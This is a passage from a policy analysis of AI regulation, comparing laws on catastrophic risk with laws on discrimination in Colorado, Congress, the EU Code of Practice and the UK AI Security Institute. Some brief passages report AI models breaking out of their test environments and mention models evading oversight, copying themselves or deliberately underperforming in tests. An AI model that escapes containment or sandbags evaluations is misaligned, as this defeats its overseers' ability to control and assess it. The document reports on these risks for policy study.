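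None of this took effect. Legislators moved the start date from February 2026 to 30 June, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains. Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by Musk's AI company, xAI, could delay it. Colorado's attorney general had already responded to that suit by agreeing temporarily not to enforce the original law.

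Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado's new law drops the earlier act's duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments. An organisation must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation must explain the decision within 30 days, and the person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

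The right to human review requires a reviewer who has the authority to overrule the decision, the training to judge it, and access to the main factors behind the system's output, and who does not simply defer to the system. Like the right to review that the Council of Europe's treaty left out, this could slow accumulated delegation a little. However, an organisation owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A company that has let its experienced claims staff go could argue that a proper review now costs too much, so its obligation might shrink as its dependence on AI grows.

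Neither version of Colorado's law would do much about the 200 insurers. Insurers covered by the state's separate law on algorithms and consumer data generally count as complying with the new version. When insurers overpay, no customer receives an unfavourable decision, so none has a reason to complain. The original version's impact assessments would not have helped either, because each organisation would have assessed only its own system, and only for discrimination.

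### Did one kind of law cost the other?

Frontier-model laws spread in 2025 and 2026 while Colorado cut back its discrimination law, which is the pattern crowding out would produce. But the public explanations for Colorado's decision concern other causes, and none of the lawyers, campaigners and reporters cited here blames the cutback on a bill about catastrophic risk.

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between people who wanted more consumer protection and people worried about costs. Technology companies warned that the original law would drive business out of the state. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act reflected a wider fear of overregulation. EPIC adds that the US Justice Department moved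 to join xAI's suit challenging parts of the Colorado law as unconstitutional, and that Governor Polis had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The administration objected to rules on discrimination as such, which has little to do with fear of rogue AI.

The two kinds of law also affect different numbers of businesses. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large developers, most of which already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Colorado's original law could affect any employer, lender or hospital that used AI for important decisions, so it had far more potential opponents. This could explain why legislators found laws like SB 53 easier to pass, even if they cared equally about both dangers.

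Critics who suspect the companies' motives can still find support in this record. Musk cautiously backed SB 1047, and his company later sued over Colorado's law. In Illinois, industry lobbyists urged legislators to build a "de facto" national standard from the New York and California laws, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Companies evidently prefer some kinds of regulation to others, but a simple preference for laws about catastrophe would not explain the opposition to SB 1047. They may prefer uniform state laws that require less of them. SB 315 also passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 as part of a package of eight bills, so legislators there did not have to choose a single AI bill for the year.

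SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all state that the duties they impose are in addition to those in existing law, so a company that reports on catastrophic risk must still obey laws against discrimination.

### Broader and narrower bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) comes closest of any federal bill to covering both sides' concerns. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it on the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

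The programme would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control and deceptive behaviour by a model, but also "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The Energy Department would have to report to Congress on these dangers and recommend responses. The bill sets no minimum for deaths or damage, and the harm need not come from a single incident. At least on paper, one bill can address both runaway AI and structural harm.

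The bill's methods suit only some of these dangers. The programme is mostly classified tests, plans for containing a model and attempts to break its safeguards. Such tests would reveal little about job losses, which depend on what employers do. The department could commission other research for its report to Congress, but the bill does not describe any.

Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also unusually broad. It includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which can happen in an ordinary malfunction, so it might cover a correlated error by accident. If the insurers had instructed their model to apply the exclusion clause correctly, its $2 billion mistake could arguably qualify, even though the model did not resist anyone. The definition would still exclude accumulated delegation, in which people gradually stop supervising a system that follows its instructions.

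Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. Other senators were working on a narrower safety bill. Semafor reported that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was drafting it with the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz said it was about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", a description that leaves out loss of control along with discrimination and work. By the end of the month, bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

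On 29 September, a Republican objection blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. Belmore (2026) wrote in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to keep trying. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that an earlier Warner bill would have given the National Security Agency access to such models at least 21 days before release. The agency could not have stopped the release or required changes. The White House already had a voluntary scheme under which companies could offer models for cybersecurity testing.

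The agenda Warner announced in July covered competition and help for workers as well as safety (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation and that Congress was far from a consensus. These were the obstacles to Warner's review bill, rather than a rival bill on discrimination.

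Congress could pass a law on dangerous AI models that also cancels state rules on hiring or lending, depending on its wording. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A law that made this trade would be direct evidence that one agenda had set back the other. However, it could also cancel SB 53, and a safety group complained that the House plan did too little about advanced AI.

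### The White House Accord

On the day of the objection to Warner's bill, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. As described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers:

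1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

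In one respect this goes further than SB 53, which asks developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an audit. However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text vaguely allows for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

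The part about hacking probably reflects the events of that summer. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. The accord contains no similar response to the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship. Its controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, but do not require buyers such as the military to check model outputs.

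The accord reportedly also has no commitments on discrimination, jobs or the number of organisations that rely on one model. An auditor who assessed the developer behind the 200 insurers' losses might find nothing wrong with any of the four layers, because the model had not hacked anything, helped make a weapon or escaped its controls.

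## What happened to systemic risk in the European Union's rules?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm. It has one set of rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and lending, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic risk". The independent experts who drafted a code of practice for these models first included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer must assess, but took it off that list in March 2025. One reason they gave was that other rules, including those on sensitive uses, would handle such risks better. The EU has since postponed the rules on sensitive uses to December 2027.

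### Two tracks

One track of the AI Act regulates systems according to what they are used for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, includes among its examples of "high-risk" uses software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. Companies that supply or use such systems will have duties such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. These rules apply regardless of how powerful the model is, so they can cover a modest credit-scoring program.

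The other track depends on what a model can do. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American frontier-model laws. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by a broad list of effects and a narrow cause. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it. But it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities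 that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A frontier model that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants may well violate fundamental rights, but a much simpler program could do the same, so it is doubtful that this risk is specific to frontier capabilities.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, support both readings. Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Recital 111, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, starts from the premise that such risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it also allows the EU to classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its reach.

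### From six risks to four

Legislators left the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to meet binding duties. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they published three drafts before the final text of July 2025.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
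| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of "loss of human oversight" | No entry of its own | Part of loss of control |
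| Large-scale discrimination | Required | Required | Optional | To consider, but not on the main list |

The first draft provided most explicitly for agentless failures. It sorted risks by who or what drives them, and one option was "none", for cases with no clear actor. It also allowed for risks that develop gradually. A month later, the drafters replaced this scheme with a list of features that had helped them choose which risks to include. Accumulated delegation fits one of these features, irreversibility, well, but it doesn't fit another, "high velocity". Both features remain in the final Code, where they count towards treating a risk as systemic but are not required.

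The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) also came closest to covering correlated error. Its entry on discrimination included the possibility of a model passing illegal bias on to many systems built on it. Developers looking for further risks had to consider a secondary list, which mentioned the single points of failure that arise when a whole system depends on only a few models. The list also included risks to human agency.

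The second draft renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight". Its examples were models that evade oversight, deceive people or speed up AI research. None involved people who stop checking a system's work, though the new name sounds as if it would cover that. The final text went back to "loss of control", and its examples again concern what a model does or is like, such as resisting changes to its goals.

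Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* confirms that the third draft removed discrimination from the required list. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, kept the four remaining risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

### The search for other risks

Besides assessing those four risks, a developer that signs the Code must list other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes risks to non-discrimination, privacy and economic security, as well as risks from the concentration of power. It should also take into account past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and information from the Commission's AI Office.

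The developer then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk on its list. The sources can include discriminatory bias and the number of businesses that use the model. To count as systemic, a risk must meet every part of the Act's definition, including being specific to high-impact capabilities.

Any risk that the developer identifies as systemic gets nearly the same treatment as the main four. The developer must write scenarios for it, run tests, estimate its probability and severity, and decide before release whether it is acceptable. The developer has slightly more freedom than with the main four in how it sets the limit of acceptable risk. A developer that never considered discrimination would break its commitments, so critics who say that the Code ignores discrimination overstate their case.

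However, the developer is the first to decide whether discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, and deciding that it does would mean more work and possibly a delayed release. The developer could reason that simpler models also discriminate, conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and do no further work on it. The Commission could challenge that conclusion, but the drafters' reading of the definition would support the developer.

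### Objections to the third draft

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had published the attending critics' letter after Bletchley, set out the fullest objection in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Act already limits these duties to the most capable models, and the drafters had also required each risk to come from the capabilities that set those models apart. CDT wanted developers to consider scale as well. A familiar harm such as bias can become much larger when thousands of products share a model, even if the model's newest abilities have nothing to do with it.

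CDT also argued that some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that greater capabilities do not remove bias and can make one form of it worse. It is weaker evidence on the legal point, because a risk can grow with capabilities without being specific to the most capable models.

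Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that March, objecting that the drafters were using a voluntary code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed on. CAIDP, a digital policy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Civil society groups warned in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that developers could also withhold information about the optional risks from European companies building on their models.

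Some critics of the list did not want it longer. *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agent later broke into, described two of the remaining categories as among "the most problematic" and raised concerns about their effect on smaller developers.

Some of the support for the critics' argument has since weakened. CDT pointed out that the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated privacy as a systemic risk, and called the Code an outlier from a growing international consensus. A year later, the second edition dropped its sections on privacy and bias. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence of what experts think.

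### The drafters' reasons

In December 2024, the drafters published several tests for choosing risks. They asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a developer could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had shown that such an assessment was possible. These tests are sensible, since requiring developers to measure something nobody can measure would only create paperwork. But a lack of evidence or methods does not explain why discrimination was removed from the required list three months later. It was still on the list when the drafters published the tests, and researchers had been testing models for bias for years.

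The legal argument is stronger. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs called specificity to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They also mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which risks these had affected. Their reading fits the opening words of Article 3(65). Loss of control fits that reading particularly well, because a weak model would be unlikely to escape anyone's control.

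The same test is less clear-cut for some of the other risks, because people can make propaganda and carry out cyberattacks with older models, or with none. The drafters addressed this by specifying "large-scale sophisticated" attacks and significantly enhanced powers of persuasion. They could perhaps have described discrimination similarly, for example as bias that a model passes to many products because it is capable enough to be used in all of them.

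The reason that matters most for the wider dispute is overlap with other rules. CDT quotes the third draft as saying that the optional risks are "better addressed" through the Act's rules on AI systems or through other laws, such as data protection law. Britain made the same argument at Bletchley when it left bias to other bodies. This division of work is reasonable if the other rules cover the same harm and are in force.

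The Act's high-risk rules cover only some of the risks that frontier models pose to fundamental rights. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, and the model is biased against some applicants. As CDT explains, the company has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own tool or by giving its customers technical information. It probably can't retrain the underlying model. The third draft of the Code of Practice required the model's developer to document how it looked for bias in its training data, but not to share that information with companies like this one. If a product built on the same model has a use outside the high-risk categories, the Act may not require any assessment of its effects on fundamental rights.

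Other EU laws leave gaps too. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Data protection law can apply to a model, but regulators decide case by case whether it does. The AI Act itself requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights. Developers may therefore have to report discrimination that the Code did not require them to assess beforehand.

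### The Digital Omnibus

The overlap argument became weaker in 2026, when the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable. Parliament adopted the law on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Rules for AI in regulated products, such as software that assists in surgery, move to August 2028.

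The duties for frontier models have applied since August 2025. The rules on hiring and lending were originally due 12 months later, but the Omnibus extends that gap to 28 months. If discrimination had stayed on the Code's main list, the companies that signed the Code would be assessing their models for it during this time. EU equality law and data protection law still apply, so employers can't legally discriminate. But enforcing these laws often depends on a victim suspecting discrimination, whereas the postponed rules would require companies to look for problems in advance.

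The EU kept the high-risk track. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that legislators rolled back nothing already in force, and they added a ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight are unchanged for the uses whose rules were postponed. The division of labour could still work from December 2027 if the EU keeps to that date.

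There is also little sign that fear of rogue AI caused the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo describes the official justifications as simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave Brussels more time. Preparation was also running late. On 19 May 2026, less than 11 weeks before the rules were supposed to start, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*).

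The Code's drafters removed discrimination from the main list because of how they read the law, and legislators later delayed the alternative for economic and practical reasons. Together, these decisions left a gap that could have arisen without either group intending it. Critics can fairly say that the narrower list made the delay more harmful, even though concern about loss of control did not cause the delay.

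### Would a correlated error count?

Suppose the ten lenders from the earlier example all build their credit checks on one frontier model. Their shared error would spread along the value chain almost exactly as Article 3(65) describes. Wrongly refusing 50,000 people might not have a significant impact on a market as large as the EU's, but a similar error across most EU banks would. The harm could affect society as a whole even if the people refused shared no protected characteristic.

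The difficulty is again the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A modest program can also cause correlated errors, so on the drafters' reading the risk of such errors probably fails the test. A lawyer could reply that only the most capable models are good enough for banks, hospitals and ministries to adopt at the same time, and that dependence on this scale is specific to those models. The definition mentions reach, but as a way for a risk to affect the market, not as a substitute for capabilities. If the lenders use an ordinary credit-scoring program, the risk does not qualify, because the program is not a general-purpose model.

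The final Code does not explicitly require anyone to assess correlated error. It also dropped single points of failure and human agency, which the second draft had included as examples. A conscientious developer could still raise the problem under economic security and point to the number of businesses that use its model. On the high-risk track, a lender will have to assess how its own credit scoring affects fundamental rights, but it could do this thoroughly without learning that nine competitors use the same model.

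Dobbe had identified part of the difficulty in February 2025, while the drafters were still at work. He objected that they had assigned technical and non-technical measures to different working groups, although system safety treats them together. The final text partly addresses this objection because signatories agree to consider the other software that companies may build a model into. But signatories would still assess one product at a time, so they would miss a correlated error.

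A developer that runs the model on its own servers may be the only company that receives requests from all ten lenders. The Code lists privacy-protecting analysis of a model's inputs and outputs as an example of monitoring after release. Such analysis could in principle reveal that the same people keep getting poor assessments, but the developer would have to match applicants across competing banks, which their contracts and data protection law might well forbid. The developer also might never learn which applicants the banks finally refused.

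## What were the AI safety institutes set up to study, and what did they drop?

The research done by public AI safety institutes is better evidence of governments' priorities than most declarations, because an institute needs staff to study a harm, while a summit text can mention one in a sentence. Britain's institute, the first of these, was set up in 2023 and promised to examine risks ranging from biased chatbots to loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government removed bias from its remit, renamed it the AI Security Institute and kept its research on loss of control. The American institute changed in a similar way four months later.

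### A broad promise

On the last day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that had spent four months preparing to evaluate the most capable models.

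In the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute, the UK government listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that could help criminals or weapon makers, societal impacts, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included privacy harms, biased reasoning and "systemic discrimination". The government also committed the institute to research that academia and industry could not do or were not doing. That rule avoids duplication, but it gave the institute a reason to leave bias to universities, which had studied it for years.

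By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute had about two dozen researchers. It then set out plans for testing models before release, covering misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, was to lead the work on societal impacts.

The same document describes a bias test that the institute designed itself. Researchers wrote profiles of imaginary teenagers and had a language model, playing each teenager's friend, recommend a career. They then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The institute chose this example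 from work it had prepared as a demonstration for Bletchley and did not present as a robust evaluation. Still, the example shows that its staff could test for discrimination in a laboratory and get a clear answer.

Such a test can also help somewhat with correlated error. If a dozen careers apps run on one model, a teenager who tries several of them may get the same slanted advice from each. An evaluator who finds the slant in the model can warn all twelve companies at once. This works only when the error depends on a trait the evaluator thinks to vary, such as sex or class, so the test would miss an error that affects a random mix of people.

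### Bias slips down the list

The institute soon did less on bias than its founders had promised. Its first technical blog post on model evaluations gave results from tests run in April 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, those tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but not societal impacts.

By October 2024 the institute had changed what it meant by societal impacts. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes them mainly as psychological risks, such as a model manipulating people's beliefs or giving harmful advice, and does not list bias. The societal impacts team had also begun to consider whether AI could help criminals or destabilise society. The institute said it looked for the risks "with the greatest potential for harm", subjects where government had special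 expertise, and gaps in other people's work.

Each of those criteria counts against studying bias. Discrimination usually harms many people moderately, the government's special expertise is in matters like weapons and intelligence, and plenty of academics already test models for bias. The criteria favour work on biological weapons at least as much as work on loss of control. The list came out before Donald Trump won the 2024 election and four months before the renaming, so neither event can explain why bias was missing from it.

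### Grants for risks outside the model

As bias was fading from its evaluations, the institute was expanding in another direction. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, the programme was meant to broaden the institute's remit, and its first phase was worth £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

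Applicants could not propose to improve a model. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the rule with AI-generated misinformation. A project could help people to trust legitimate content when AI output is unreliable, but it could not try to make a model's output more accurate. The guidance cites Roel Dobbe's work on system safety. Months later, he criticised the first *International AI Safety Report* for neglecting that tradition.

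The guidance also invited work on both harms that the summit texts had barely touched. It defined "systemic overreliance" as many users or infrastructure companies acting on incorrect outputs, or being unprepared when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable. It warned of "large-scale coordinated failures" in finance and suggested studying whether AI could make several transport systems fail at once. A study of the ten lenders with one credit model would clearly have been in scope.

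More than 300 teams applied. Reviewers shortlisted 82 proposals, and the institute chose the final 20, which it announced under its new name in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Judging by their titles, these five come closest to delegation or correlated error:

| Project | Lead organisation | Nearest concern |
|---|---|---|
| Work for AI Safety | Queen Mary University of London | How workplaces can counter systemic risks |
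| Evolving Human-AI Competencies | King's College London | Skills of people who work with automated machinery |
| Building a learning infrastructure for systemic AI safety | University of Nottingham | How to investigate incidents that involve a whole system |
| AI-enabled Guide for Investment Strategies | University of Edinburgh | AI in finance |
| Strategic Decision-Making and Cooperation among AI Agents | University of Leeds | AI agents that interact in telecoms networks |

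None of the 20 titles mentions many organisations making the same mistake. The Nottingham project could cover such cases, since investigators have to notice a shared error before anyone can learn from it. The list doesn't show whether anyone applied to study shared errors, so the gap may reflect what researchers wanted to study more than what the institute preferred.

Other projects study risks in courts, hospitals and hazardous industries, the use of AI in local government, and the privacy of people whose photographs reveal where they are. Jack Stilgoe, who had criticised the attention to existential risk before Bletchley, co-leads the photograph project. Together the 20 grants cost at most £4 million, less than half the sum announced in Seoul.

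### "It will not focus on bias"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the institute's emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team, to be run with the Home Office, and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said that its work "won't change".

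Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are fit to use. He ended the letter by discussing loss of control. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore such risks.

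In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That was roughly true in October 2024 but not in 2023, when the government promised work on bias in both the launch announcement and the founding paper. The institute had apparently stopped giving priority to bias before Kyle formally excluded it, which would explain his claim that nothing would change. The exclusion still mattered, because a new research director could have revived a neglected subject but would hesitate to revive one the minister had ruled out.

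"Freedom of speech" was a strange thing to drop, because the institute had evaluated disinformation but not freedom of speech. American conservatives had accused AI safety bodies of promoting censorship, and the phrase may have been meant to reassure them, though nobody in the British government has confirmed this.

Kyle argued, as Britain had at Bletchley, that somebody else would handle bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which the government launched in October 2023, offered at most £400,000 for projects to reduce discrimination in AI systems, about 0.6% of what the institute now receives in a year. In October 2025 another minister, Baroness Lloyd (2025), made a stronger version of the argument in *AI Security Institute*. She said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, with the help of equality and data protection law.

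In July 2026, the government abolished Kyle's old department and distributed its functions. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and online safety and misinformation went to the culture department. The fact sheet does not mention bias in AI. Someone in government presumably took over the subject, but it is no longer handled where Kyle said it would be when he removed it from the institute.

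### Critics on both sides

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Safety Institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for the harms they had promised to tackle through it. He also pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that more could turn the public against the technology. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carried a fuller version of his statement, in which he called national security an essential duty of government but said the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment "has not gone away".

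The AI Now Institute, whose director had spoken at Bletchley about companies' growing power, was worried about governments bringing frontier models into defence. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, did not mention bias in her statement, but warned that attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses and extract sensitive data from them. She thought an institute that applied only superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could end up approving systems that were not ready, and that evaluators should be insulated from partnerships with the industry. The false report about the Chinese ship, a year later, was a different kind of failure, but it also happened because a military user trusted a system that nobody had checked well enough for the task.

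A third objection came from people who worried about advanced AI itself, including the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned on catastrophic risks. The group argued in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute had limited itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as a terrorist or a fraudster. Security usually implies an adversary, while safety also covers accidents. The group warned that as people hand more decisions to AI, a malfunction in a power grid or a financial market could be devastating. It compared the new focus to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who the pilot is.

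The group wrote this before Kyle's letter, which kept risks from models within the remit, so it was too pessimistic about loss of control. But it was right about how the government presented the change. Nearly all of the examples ministers gave have a culprit, which agentless failures lack by definition. Deborah Stone's account of causal stories suggests that politicians who want public support would choose examples with someone to blame. A group worried about runaway AI was also among those who complained, though it should have benefited if the simplest version of the crowding-out claim were right.

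### What the institute studies now

After it was renamed, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk. The agenda describes one of them, societal resilience, as new for 2025. This area covers risks that emerge as people and organisations use AI widely, such as "widespread human overreliance on AI systems", unstable markets caused by interacting AI agents, and threats to the economy from changes in employment. The institute therefore gave more attention to delegation to AI at the same time as it dropped bias as a subject.

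| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Evaluation priorities, October 2024 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Overreliance across society | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Effects on employment | Not an evaluation area | Not listed | Yes |

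But the areas were at very different stages. For loss of control, the institute had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, and it planned to study whether models deliberately underperform in tests. For cyberattacks, it had more than 80 automated evaluations. For societal resilience, it mostly planned to collect evidence through interviews, case studies and data on how organisations use AI. That was a sensible start on a subject with few established measures, but it left research on overreliance years behind research on the other two areas.

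The institute also borrowed methods from system safety. To map how people might lose control of an AI system, its researchers use the technique that Barrett and colleagues apply. They could also use it to study a welfare office that has stopped checking its software, but the agenda mentions the technique only for autonomous systems.

Another research area, human influence, continues part of the earlier work on societal impacts. Its researchers run experiments on persuasion, emotional attachment to chatbots and subtle steering of people's choices. They also plan to measure whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves users better or worse off. In 2023, the question about AI career advice was whether rich and poor teenagers get different advice, but the stated question is now about users' wellbeing.

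Work published under a label such as "societal resilience" can also mark a return to studying misuse. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute used that heading for a post about evaluating how AI could assist fraud and cybercrime. Counting publications by theme would therefore be misleading unless someone read each one.

### Staff and money

In November 2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants. It gave seven examples of research areas. Three of them, alignment, control and autonomy, concern systems that might act against people's wishes. Cyber misuse and safeguards concern people who misuse AI systems, and human influence and societal resilience cover wider effects. The institute's public description does not break down staff or budget by theme, so the number of areas in each group does not show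 how the money is divided.

The grants allow a rougher comparison. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, with about £15 million to fund research on making AI systems behave as intended. That is nearly four times the most the 20 systemic grants could have cost. The Challenge Fund, which opened three weeks after the renaming, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The AI Security Institute justified this fund partly by the danger that failures in financial markets, healthcare or energy could disrupt whole systems, so some of the money may go to research on agentless failures.

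The government announced much larger sums before the autumn budget of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists another £120 million for the institute and a combined £295 million for three programmes on biological and cyber threats. A separate £10 million a year will fund research on how AI will change jobs and industry. Work on employment therefore received far less than security, and most of the new security money is for defence against attackers and diseases rather than rogue models.

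### The American institute drops "safety"

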